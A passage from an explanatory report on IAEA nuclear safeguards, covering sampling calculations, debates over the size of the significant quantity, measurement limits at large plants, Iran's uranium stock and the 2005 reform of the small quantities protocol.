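If inspectors check *n* of the *N* items at random, each dummy escapes with probability 1 − *n/N*, and all *d* dummies escape with probability of about (1 − *n/N*)^*d*. Setting this last probability equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

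Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A significant quantity is 8 kg, so a state would have to empty four containers to get one, and *d* = 4. With *b* = 0.1, the fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 100 × (1 − 0.562) is 43.8, so inspectors check 44 containers. The exact probability of missing all four emptied containers is 9.4%, just within the 10% allowed. If inspectors checked only 43, it would be slightly over 10%.

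The next table changes one input at a time. Every row has 100 items.

| Case | d | b | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg items, 90% detection | 4 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 2 kg items, 95% detection | 4 | 0.05 | 53 |
| 2 kg items, 50% detection | 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 kg items, 90% detection | 16 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 8 kg items, 90% detection | 1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 2 kg items, if the significant quantity were 4 kg | 2 | 0.1 | 69 |

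Small items need less checking because a state would have to tamper with many of them and inspectors would have to find only one. The workload also depends on the choice of significant quantity. As the last row shows, halving it would raise the sample from 44 containers to 69, even with the same material in the store.

The same reasoning applies at reactors, where the inspection goal for sampling is the number of fuel assemblies that together contain one significant quantity. An assembly from a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, holds at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium. If two out of 100 assemblies, together holding one significant quantity, had been replaced with dummies, inspectors would have to measure 69 of the 100 for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy.

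The rule assumes that inspectors can reliably tell a dummy from the real thing by measuring it. A state could instead take 1 kg from each of eight containers. Inspectors would need to check only about 25 containers to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the eight, but they would need an instrument precise enough to show that half the plutonium was gone. Inspectors may therefore combine quick checks on many items with careful measurements on a few.

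In its early years the IAEA usually aimed for a detection probability of at least 90%, and most often 95%. It also aimed for a false alarm probability below 5%. The rate of false accusations was far lower, because inspectors followed up anomalies before drawing conclusions.

The percentages cover only what inspectors learn from the accounts and measurements. According to the IAEA booklet, the agency had no satisfactory way to calculate how much cameras and seals added to the chance of detection. The 90% in a plant's sampling plan was therefore not its overall detection probability, which nobody knew.

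Inspection planning has changed since then, but it still uses the significant quantity. Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote the Safeguards Criteria, which fixed the activities for each type of plant on the assumption that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon. The IAEA has since moved to plans for individual states, in which planners work out the routes by which the state could acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. They then set targets for each route, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Changing the required probability changes *b* and therefore the sample size.

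### Where the goal was out of reach

The significant quantity was a guideline for the IAEA as a whole, and the agency set separate inspection goals for individual plants. When setting these goals, it considered the accuracy of available measurements, the size and type of the plant, the form of the material, and what it could reasonably ask of the operator. Some of the goals were much stricter than one significant quantity, and a few were looser.

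Detection goals were among the strictest at research reactors, where inspectors aimed to notice if a single fuel assembly was missing. An assembly normally held no more than 400 g of highly enriched uranium, roughly a sixtieth of a significant quantity. The goal was this strict because inspectors could easily count the assemblies, not because 400 g was dangerous by itself.

Large plants that handled loose material had the opposite problem, because measurement errors were generally around 1% of the material measured, and 1% of a big plant's throughput can exceed a significant quantity. If a plant handled 2 tonnes of plutonium between stocktakings, for example, a 1% error would be 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. In the early 1980s, no plutonium or highly enriched uranium plant of that size was yet under safeguards. At the smaller plants, with one exception, inspectors could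 still reach the goal of one significant quantity through accounting, though sometimes with difficulty.

At a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium, the IAEA had to set a detection goal of up to five significant quantities, or 375 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA booklet acknowledges that a state could have diverted one significant quantity at such a plant without inspectors there detecting it at the desired confidence. In defence of the goal, it says that inspectors might still detect a loss smaller than the goal, though with a lower probability. It adds that a state would have to enrich the uranium further or irradiate it in a reactor before using it in a weapon, which would give the agency more chances to detect the diversion.

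The second defence works only if the enrichment plant or reactor is under safeguards. Inspectors have little chance of seeing the next step at a secret plant, and according to the same booklet, they had no right to search a country for unreported plants. The IAEA expected national intelligence services to notice a significant secret plant and hoped that their governments would tell the Board.

A state with many plants could also take less than the inspection goal at each one and combine the amounts. The IAEA thought this would be unattractive to the state because it would require many operators to cooperate and would involve different types of material. The agency did not try to design inspections against this, arguing that governments would not accept the inspection regime required.

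Inspectors often could not finish the work they had planned. In 1979 they carried out 39% of the routine inspection effort specified in the detailed arrangements for each plant, and in 1981 about 54%. The IAEA reported that it still largely met its quantity goals at most of the sensitive plants, but that it had cut back inspections at some of the less sensitive ones to do so. The agency therefore gave priority to the goal for direct-use material when resources ran short.

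### The exemption limits in significant quantities

The drafters set the paragraph 37 limits in 1971, about six years before the IAEA had official values for a significant quantity, so they could not have set the limits as fractions of those values. They did have the 1967 threshold amounts. Comparing the limits with the later significant quantities shows how much material a state could keep under the small quantities protocol, measured by the standard the agency applied everywhere else.

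| Material | Most that a state could hold under the protocol | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1/8 |
| Uranium-233 (20% or more of the uranium) | 1 kg of uranium-233 | 1/8 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 1 kg of uranium-235 | 1/25 |
| Uranium at 4% | 125 kg (5 kg of uranium-235) | 1/15 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 1 |
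| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 |

The limit and the significant quantity are the same for the last three materials. The IAEA may have reused the older limits when it set significant quantities for these materials, but the only explanation it gives for natural uranium is that 10 tonnes contain roughly 75 kg of uranium-235.

The share for low-enriched uranium varies with enrichment, because the formula in paragraph 37 squares the enrichment, while the significant quantity is based on the weight of uranium-235. For enrichment *e*, written as a fraction, the share is 1/(375 × *e*). At 1% enrichment a state could hold about a quarter of a significant quantity, and at 4% a fifteenth. Just below 20% it could hold only a seventy-fifth, the tightest limit for any material. At 20% the share rises to a twenty-fifth, because the significant quantity drops from 75 kg to 25 kg.

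These differences matter most when a state has made a mistake or is hiding something. If a state believes it has 1 kg of plutonium but really has 2 kg, it has broken the limit but still has only a quarter of a significant quantity. The natural uranium limit leaves no such margin because it is already a full significant quantity, 10 tonnes. A state that made the same mistake there would have 20 tonnes, or two significant quantities.

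A state at the separate exemption limits for plutonium, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium would hold a little over three significant quantities. That total overstates the danger, since the state would have to enrich or irradiate nearly all of the material first. But inspectors at a fuel plant in another country would be trying to detect the disappearance of the same tonnage of natural uranium, depleted uranium or thorium.

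There is a reasonable case for the unevenness. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium can be made into a weapon within days or weeks, so protection has to come from keeping the amount small. Natural uranium takes months to convert even if a state has every plant ready, and much longer if it has to build them. That delay can make up for the missing margin in quantity, as long as someone checks often enough to catch the conversion before it is finished.

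Under the original protocol, states reported their trade annually, so a state that imported 9 tonnes of natural uranium in January might not have to tell the IAEA until after the year had ended. The agency currently estimates that converting natural uranium could take as little as three months. Its one-year timeliness goal for natural uranium assumes at least one stocktaking a year that inspectors can verify, but states under the protocol had no such stocktaking.

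## 1990 to 2026: disputes over whether the significant quantity is the right size

Since the early 1990s, critics have made two complaints about the significant quantity. The first is that 8 kg of plutonium is far more than a weapon needs, so inspectors should look for smaller losses. The second is that inspectors at the largest plants can't measure even a loss of 8 kg. If both are right, lowering the figure would widen the gap between the loss the IAEA aims to detect and the smallest loss it can detect through material accounting.

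### The case for lower values

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called the IAEA's significant quantities technically indefensible. They wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, which had asked the agency in August 1994 to cut its values for direct-use material about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. German authorities had recently seized nuclear material, apparently smuggled from Russia, in amounts that looked small against the 8 kg threshold but serious against the proposed 1 kg.

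Cochran and Paine argued mainly from history: US designers had known since about 1950 that a weapon could use much less material than the IAEA assumed, and much of that knowledge had since become public. The IAEA accepted that "highly sophisticated techniques" could reduce the amount, but treated them as special cases available only to nuclear-weapon states. Cochran and Paine replied that safeguards also cover countries with highly developed nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, so the threshold should assume a capable adversary. A threshold stated as a quantity becomes less useful as people learn to achieve the same result with less, and limits on AI training compute have the same problem.

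They also wanted the threshold well below the minimum needed for a weapon, because a state could combine material from several places. They objected to the IAEA's allowance for manufacturing losses as well, because a state could recover much of the lost material.

Some US government figures were already lower than the IAEA's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its strictest security rules to 2 kg or more of plutonium or 5 kg or more of uranium-235. The US Energy Department uses 4 kg as its significant quantity for plutonium, according to a 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory report published by the campaign group SRS Watch. The report attributes the difference from the IAEA's 8 kg to the two organisations' different assumptions about their adversary.

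| Benchmark | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US Energy Department significant quantity | 4 kg | |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, strictest security rules | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg |

The US security rules are a weaker precedent than they look, because they guard against thieves.

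Cochran and Paine illustrated the effect of the change with a small plant that makes plutonium fuel. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium seems to go missing, and the operator says it is stuck in the equipment. The operator can measure the stuck plutonium only to within about 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. The uncertainty takes about five years to approach 8 kg, the point at which the IAEA would become seriously concerned. With a threshold of 1 kg, the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and a full clean-out within the first year.

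### The IAEA's answer

The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states set the benchmarks. He said they preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 plants, and Kyd thought the bill could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses.

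That was a rough estimate, but a lower threshold would surely require more inspection. In the earlier example of a store with 100 containers of 2 kg each, inspectors check 44 containers to have a 90% chance of catching an 8 kg loss. With a 1 kg threshold, the loss of a single container's contents would exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to check 90 containers for the same chance of catching it.

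In September 1994, Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's head of safeguards, sent the formal reply, which Cochran and Paine reprint. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, taking into account the mass and isotopic make-up of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and each time had found too little reason to change them. He added that detection is a continuum, because inspectors have some chance of catching a loss of any size.

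The example of the store supports his last point. If a state has emptied two of the 100 containers, taking 4 kg, inspectors who check 44 of them have a 69% chance of finding at least one dummy. If it has emptied only one, the chance is 44%. A threshold twice as high as it should be therefore weakens the check without removing it.

Outside experts disagreed about the right number. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium figure lowered "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less". Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, thought announcing a lower standard would be a mistake, because it wasn't clear that terrorist groups could make a weapon with so little. Mark's objection doesn't apply to the argument about Japan and Germany, since IAEA safeguards exist to check governments rather than terrorist groups.

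The nuclear industry suspected that the real aim was to shut down reprocessing. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company that reprocessed spent fuel, called this the hidden agenda. She argued that refitting plants to measure smaller quantities would be prohibitively expensive, and that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. Cochran said openly that he would prefer to have no weapons-usable material in commerce. If it stayed in commerce, he wanted safeguards good enough to protect it.

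Cochran and Paine have the better argument under the IAEA's own "cannot be excluded" definition, since the agency's spokesman accepted that smaller amounts could be enough for a bomb. The figure is easier to defend as a planning target, set at a level that governments were willing to pay inspectors to meet. But the definition is worded like a statement about physics, and most people outside the agency read it that way.

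### What the advisers decided

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, the panel that helped set the values in the 1970s, is also supposed to advise on whether they remain valid. Its reports are confidential to the Director General and IAEA staff, according to *SAGSI*, an account by Carlson, who chaired the panel from 2001 to 2006. The Board received regular outlines of the panel's agenda and work until 1989, when the IAEA discontinued them.

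In 2003 and 2004 the panel reviewed the Safeguards Criteria, the detailed inspection rules that put the significant quantity into practice. Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) quotes an IAEA statement that the panel found the criteria "basically sound" and made the wider use of newer methods its priority. The significant quantity values did not change. Because of the confidentiality, outsiders can't tell how seriously the panel considered an eightfold cut, or whether its members disagreed.

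James Larrimore, who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, also proposed in 2009 that the IAEA redefine its categories for plutonium and natural uranium in some states and modify the timeliness goal for low-enriched uranium in others. More than a decade later, he noted in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the agency could still take up these suggestions.

### Measurement error at large plants

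Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised the other complaint in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a research group in Washington. He argued that large plants handling plutonium as a powder or liquid could not meet the IAEA's detection goal with the measurement methods of the time. Lyman, who revisited Miller's paper 15 years later, gives the formula for the smallest loss that the accounts could be expected to reveal:

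smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between stocktakings

The factor of 3.29 comes from the two error rates the IAEA was willing to accept. Even when nothing is missing, measurement errors scatter the material unaccounted for (MUF) around zero. Inspectors must set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero so that a plant with nothing missing triggers it only 5% of the time. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold to trigger it 95% of the time, for a total of 3.29.

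At the IAEA's reference error of 1% for reprocessing, a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and takes stock annually has a standard error of 80 kg. The smallest loss inspectors could detect with 95% probability is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. Miller's estimate for the Rokkasho plant in Japan was 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

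The same plant could lose one significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, with almost no effect on its accounts. Inspectors would set the alarm threshold at about 132 kg of unaccounted-for plutonium. The alarm would go off 5% of the time if nothing were missing and about 6% of the time if 8 kg were missing. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would have to cut its standard error from 80 kg to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium it processes.

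For a time the IAEA used a relaxed standard for such plants, called the accountancy verification goal. The 1991 Safeguards Criteria do not use the term. Some observers saw the change as a move to stricter standards, but Lyman suspects it also hid how poorly conventional accounting performed.

Lyman also wanted inspectors to accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detection, as the public had done at airports after the attacks of September 2001. For the same 263 kg loss, raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 17%. Airport staff can resolve a false alarm by opening a bag, but resolving one at a reprocessing plant might mean stopping production and questioning a government's honesty.

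Some real discrepancies took years to resolve:

- **Tokai fuel plant, Japan.** By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, apparently stuck in the equipment. The instruments for measuring it had an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting open its sealed work boxes until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.
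- **Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan.** In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a gap of 206 kg, built up since 1977, between the plutonium that the plant should have received and the amount it had measured. A few months later Japan attributed 147 kg of this to waste, leftover fuel casings and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained.
- **Thorp, United Kingdom.** In 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The leak had gone unnoticed for eight months, although the pipe fed one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material.

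Lyman does not claim that anyone diverted plutonium in these cases. The cases are evidence that a large discrepancy can persist much longer than the one-month timeliness goal for separated plutonium, even when the operator does not seem to want to hide anything.

### More frequent balances, cameras and seals

Part of the problem is the year-long gap between stocktakings. If a plant takes stock more often, less plutonium passes through in each period and the absolute error for that period shrinks. The next table applies the same formula to shorter periods at the 8,000 kg plant, assuming the error stays at 1% of the plutonium processed.

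| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | Standard error | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, weekly balances would make an abrupt loss of 8 kg detectable. But the calculation is optimistic because it omits the error in measuring the plutonium inside the equipment, which the operator has to estimate each time without stopping the plant. Weekly tests with a 5% false alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year.

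Frequent balances help less when a state takes a little material at a time. Suppose inspectors add up twelve monthly balances to look for a slow loss. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the smallest detectable loss over the year is about 76 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument produces the same error every month. If all the error is of that kind, none of it cancels out, and the smallest detectable loss is again 263 kg.

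Thorp was a test of this approach. In 2001 its operator and officials from Euratom, the European inspectorate, said that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" there. After the leak, the operator said that its accounting system was not designed to track material on a more real-time basis. Lyman called the earlier claim a bluff. The accountants did, however, notice the loss in March 2005, before any safety instrument did, and the resulting search found the leak a month later.

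Cameras, seals and limits on access can reveal someone opening a container or carrying material out of a building, however large the error in the accounts. At Thorp the missing plutonium had collected inside the plant, so a monitor at the exits would correctly have raised no alarm. Cochran and Paine accept that such measures are an important addition to accounting, but they doubt that cameras and seals would catch a carefully planned diversion by the plant's own operators, who have authorised access to the material.

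The reply to Miller is therefore plausible but hard to test. An inspector who combines accounts, cameras and seals must have a better chance of detecting an 8 kg loss than the 6% chance that annual accounts alone give. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the IAEA admitted in the 1980s that it had no satisfactory way to calculate what cameras and seals add.

### From uniform rules to a plan for each state

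Both complaints concern plants that a state has declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme, and the IAEA turned its attention to undeclared material and plants. Pellaud said in a March 1994 address that nobody had ever expected safeguards to give total assurance, because a state could make weapons material in a secret parallel programme. Measuring declared plutonium more precisely would not have helped inspectors find such a programme.

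Under the Safeguards Criteria, which also took effect in 1991, inspectors did much the same work at similar plants everywhere, so they spent most of their time in the states with the largest nuclear industries. Carlson argues that areas of high proliferation risk received too little attention as a result. INFCIRC/153 had always allowed the IAEA to take a state's circumstances into account, but the agency rarely did so, perhaps because it knew little about a state beyond what it had learned through safeguards activities.

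State-level approaches, which are plans for individual countries, have gradually replaced these uniform rules, but accounting is still central. The IAEA (2014) told its members that accounting would remain "at the core of safeguards implementation", but that inspectors would pursue technical objectives instead of mechanically carrying out a fixed list of activities.

Treating states differently invites complaints of unfairness, so the agency needed a method that gave similar results for similar states. It revised its method between 2019 and 2023. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the revised method. Analysts first list a state's acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which it could obtain material for a weapon. One path might be to divert low-enriched uranium from a declared store and enrich it further in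 a secret plant.

The analysts then use the significant quantity to estimate how long each path would take. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge that a state would need to build and run such a plant. For declared plants, the analysts estimate how long the state would take to misuse them.

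The IAEA groups the resulting paths by whether they would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more. It sets higher detection goals for shorter paths and for those that involve sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment. It uses these goals to set a target for detecting each step, then chooses inspections and other checks to meet the targets. For undeclared steps, the checks include visits under the Additional Protocol and analysis of information at headquarters.

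The exact size of the significant quantity probably matters less here than in a sampling plan. Suppose a state would need 30 months to build a secret plant and four months to process one significant quantity. Halving the quantity might cut the processing time to two months, but this would shorten the whole path only from 34 months to 32, leaving it in the middle category. The difference would matter for a path close to a boundary, or for a state that already had a suitable plant.

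By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the new method to write or update plans for 45 states, all of which had the broader safeguards conclusion. In almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other visits stayed the same or fell. The agency was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, including those with no Additional Protocol.

The significant quantity also remains in use as a unit for adding up different materials. A tonne of plutonium is 125 significant quantities, while a tonne of natural uranium is a tenth of one, so a total in tonnes would be a poor measure of risk. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) uses the unit this way, reporting that the 130 states with state-level approaches held 97% of nuclear material "by significant quantity".

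Outsiders may find it harder to judge how well the agency meets its goals. In 2000 its yearly report covered performance against the quantity and timeliness goals. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that later reports gave progressively less of this technical information and more about finance (FDD 2017).

### Iran's uranium in significant quantities

People outside the IAEA mostly encounter the significant quantity when someone uses it to express a stock of nuclear material as a number of bombs. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes a passage by Lyman that describes it as "commonly understood" to be roughly the amount needed for one simple weapon.

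Iran is the most prominent current case. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If the whole stock is at 60%, the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 gives:

25 ÷ 0.6 = about 42 kg of uranium per significant quantity

440.9 ÷ 41.7 = about 10.6 significant quantities

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, gave a similar figure. He told the Associated Press that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as 10 bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had one (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). With Cochran and Paine's value of 3 kg, the same uranium would count as about 88 significant quantities. The number of bombs reported in the news therefore depends heavily on the IAEA's significant quantity, a planning figure from the 1970s.

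The calculation also assumes that the stock is unchanged since June 2025, which the IAEA can't confirm. In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had lost track of both the highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. The IAEA's timeliness goal for unirradiated highly enriched uranium is one month, and about 17 months had passed between the attacks and the report.

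The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but no other site. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran maintained inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat. The IAEA was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected. Without access to the stock or the plant, inspectors could not have detected the loss of one significant quantity or of all ten, whatever size they used for a significant quantity.

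## 1991 to 2005: how the exemption was found to be a weakness and rewritten

In the 1970s and 1980s the small quantities protocol suited the way the IAEA worked. Inspectors audited the material that states declared, so there was little to audit in a state that declared almost none. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency also began to look for what states had left out of their declarations. The protocol hindered that search in dozens of countries, and the Board rewrote it in September 2005.

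### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but some of its secret nuclear work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Energy Department, blames the failure to detect this work mostly on the rules. Routine inspections covered only agreed points inside declared facilities. Inspectors could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but such requests had come to seem confrontational, and the Director General would have needed a compelling case to make one.

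Safeguards specialists call a state's declaration correct if the state can account for everything in it, and complete if it leaves nothing out. INFCIRC/153 had always obliged the IAEA to verify both, but the agency had spent nearly all its effort on correctness. Pellaud listed three situations in which completeness is a problem. In one of them, a state gets no inspections because it has so little nuclear material.

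Iraq also changed how the IAEA thought about small amounts. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from Iraq and other cases that research with even small quantities of nuclear material can be an important sign of a hidden programme. Libya provided another example in December 2003, when it admitted irradiating uranium in its research reactor and extracting milligrams of plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2003* concludes more generally that a state can secretly advance its nuclear capabilities with very small amounts of material.

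This weakened one of the assumptions behind the exemption. A kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, so a state that hides it still has far less than the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. But it is more than enough for chemists to practise separating plutonium. However, the evidence came from states under full safeguards. Iraq and Libya both had nuclear material in facilities, so neither could have had a small quantities protocol in operation.

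### New tools that did not reach exempt states

The Board's first response was to require earlier notice of new facilities. Until 1992, the standard rule required a state to send the IAEA the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A government could build almost an entire enrichment plant without telling the IAEA and still be in compliance. IAEA staff told the Board in 1991 that they needed much earlier notice, and in February 1992 the Board agreed that states would have to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a facility or authorised somebody else to build one.

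The original protocol required six months' notice, about the same as the old 180-day rule, so at first small holders had no special treatment on this point. They had it once the rule changed in 1992, because the protocol still required only six months' notice.

Inspectors also began to use environmental sampling, collecting dust and other traces and analysing them for signs of nuclear work. According to Mayhew, the samples provided incontrovertible evidence that North Korea had reprocessed fuel without declaring it. In 1995 the Board accepted sampling wherever inspectors had access during an ad hoc, routine or special inspection, or while verifying a facility's design. Inspectors had no right to make any of those inspections under the original protocol, so they had no opportunity to take samples.

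The largest change was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about its ten-year plans for nuclear development and about fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. It must also report the location, quantity and use of any material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards. Inspectors can visit those locations, as well as mines and any building on a nuclear site. In 2003 they made 101 such visits in 21 states.

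The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and at the end of 2003 only 15 of the 70 states with an operating small quantities protocol had an Additional Protocol in force or were applying one.

By then the exemption covered much more than it had in 1974, although its wording had not changed. It originally spared small states some bookkeeping and a few visits, but thirty years later it also exempted them from most of the IAEA's work on undeclared activity.

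### How the protocol removed the evidence of eligibility

Suppose two countries have just signed safeguards agreements with the original protocol. One has 8 tonnes of pure natural uranium in a warehouse and the other has 15 tonnes. The limit is 10 tonnes, so only the first country qualifies, but both tell the IAEA that they qualify.

Under a full agreement, the initial report would show the difference between the two countries, inspectors would check that report in an ad hoc inspection, and inventory change reports would reveal any later growth. The protocol suspends all three. It leaves only the annual report on imports and exports, which would not distinguish the countries because neither trades in uranium. It also suspends special inspections, the IAEA's usual remedy when it becomes suspicious. The agency's file on each country would contain little more than its claim to qualify, so the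 two files would look the same.

The rule was circular because a state qualified for the suspension by having little material, and the suspension removed the evidence of how much it had. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2005) similarly describes how the protocols suspended the information and access that inspectors needed to independently verify a state's statement that it met the conditions, both at the start and later on.

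Outside information could sometimes help. A supplier under full safeguards would report exporting uranium to one of the two countries, and a satellite image or a tip from another government might contradict a state's claim. *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards*, published by the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, summarises a May 2005 report to the Board by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General. According to that summary, the agency had to evaluate states that had a small quantities protocol but no Additional Protocol "primarily on the basis" of outside information. Such information, when it exists, can expose a false claim, but it does little to confirm a true one, because the IAEA can infer very little about what is inside a warehouse from the lack of a tip about it.

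An Additional Protocol only partly closed the gap. ElBaradei reported that even in states with both protocols, the IAEA could not require an initial report or check the accuracy of one. Inspectors could visit locations, but they had no initial inventory to compare with what they saw. At the end of 2003, 55 states had only the small quantities protocol, and the IAEA said it had "only very limited means" to confirm that they qualified for it.

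The IAEA still drew a safeguards conclusion for those 55 states. It put them in a group of 98 states with no Additional Protocol and concluded that the nuclear material placed under safeguards in all 98 had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise adequately accounted for. This was accurate but meant little for an exempt state, because without an initial report or inspections the agency could have had almost no material on record for the conclusion to cover.

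### Building a facility while exempt

The other flaw was that a state could build a facility while keeping its protocol. Because the protocol required only six months' notice, a government whose reactor took six years to build could wait five and a half years before telling the IAEA. Until then, according to ElBaradei's report, the agency could not demand early design information or establish the status of any facility in the country.

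Six months is also too late for a proper check of the design. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that inspectors can see some features only in the earlier stages of construction. Workers later bury pipes in concrete, for example. If inspectors don't see such features in time, they have to rely on the operator's drawings.

A government that meant to hide a plant would probably ignore both the original six-month deadline and the earlier one that replaced it. The earlier deadline matters mainly because it makes secrecy a violation much sooner. If the IAEA learns of a half-built reactor that nobody has reported, it can challenge the state at once. Under the original protocol, the state could answer that it did not yet have to report the reactor.

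### Was any diversion ever established?

None of this shows that a state abused its protocol. ElBaradei reported to the Board that the IAEA had no credible information of nuclear weapons activity in any of these states, and the safeguards statement for 2003 records no indication that any of them had diverted material. The IAEA's, Mayhew's and the Arms Control Association's accounts of the 2005 decision name no state that diverted nuclear material under a small quantities protocol. Mayhew treats the reform as a case of the IAEA acting before anything had gone wrong, and contrasts it with the Additional Protocol, which followed the discoveries in Iraq.

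The IAEA had therefore shown that it could not verify whether states were eligible for the exemption. This is a weaker finding than a diversion would have been, but it also makes the clean record less reassuring. Without inventories or inspectors in a country, the agency would probably not have noticed the loss of a few hundred grams of plutonium. It had a better chance of noticing a large project such as a reactor, which is hard to hide from satellites and usually needs parts from foreign suppliers. A small laboratory or a warehouse of uranium attracts much less attention.

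### How the question reached the Board

IAEA staff knew about the weakness roughly a decade before they raised it formally. Mayhew writes that they discussed it informally during Programme 93+2, the review of safeguards that began in December 1993 and led to the Additional Protocol. The Board first received a formal warning in the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2003. Mayhew doesn't explain the delay, but a likely reason is that the staff were concentrating on the Additional Protocol, which promised much more in countries with real nuclear industries.

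The gaps became more urgent in 2003, when the IAEA found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement and Libya admitted to more than twenty years of secret work on enrichment. In response, the implementation report listed what the agency could not do in states without an Additional Protocol. The small quantities protocol comes last on the list, after undeclared sites, trade in nuclear equipment and small-scale research.

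ElBaradei's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of 28 February 2005 called the protocols "a remaining weakness in the safeguards system" and announced informal consultations. His full report, GOV/2005/33, followed on 13 May. It offered the Board two options:

- The Board could approve no more small quantities protocols and call on states that had one to rescind it. Every state would then come under the full procedures, with regular accounting reports and routine inspections.
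- The Board could keep the protocol but revise its text, so that states had to send an initial report, provide early design information and accept some inspections. States with an existing or planned facility would no longer qualify.

In his report, ElBaradei preferred abolition because only that option would restore the regular accounts and the routine visits. Neither option would have lowered the quantity limits. The IAEA had complained that it couldn't tell whether a state had less than 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and a limit of 5 tonnes would have been just as hard to check.

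### The June debate

The Board took up the report in June 2005, at the same meeting where it had to decide on a new protocol for Saudi Arabia that used the original wording. That made a discussion of general rules look like a dispute about one country. AFP's *UN Atomic Agency Signs Limited Inspection Agreement With Saudi Arabia* (2005) describes the positions diplomats took in and around the closed meeting.

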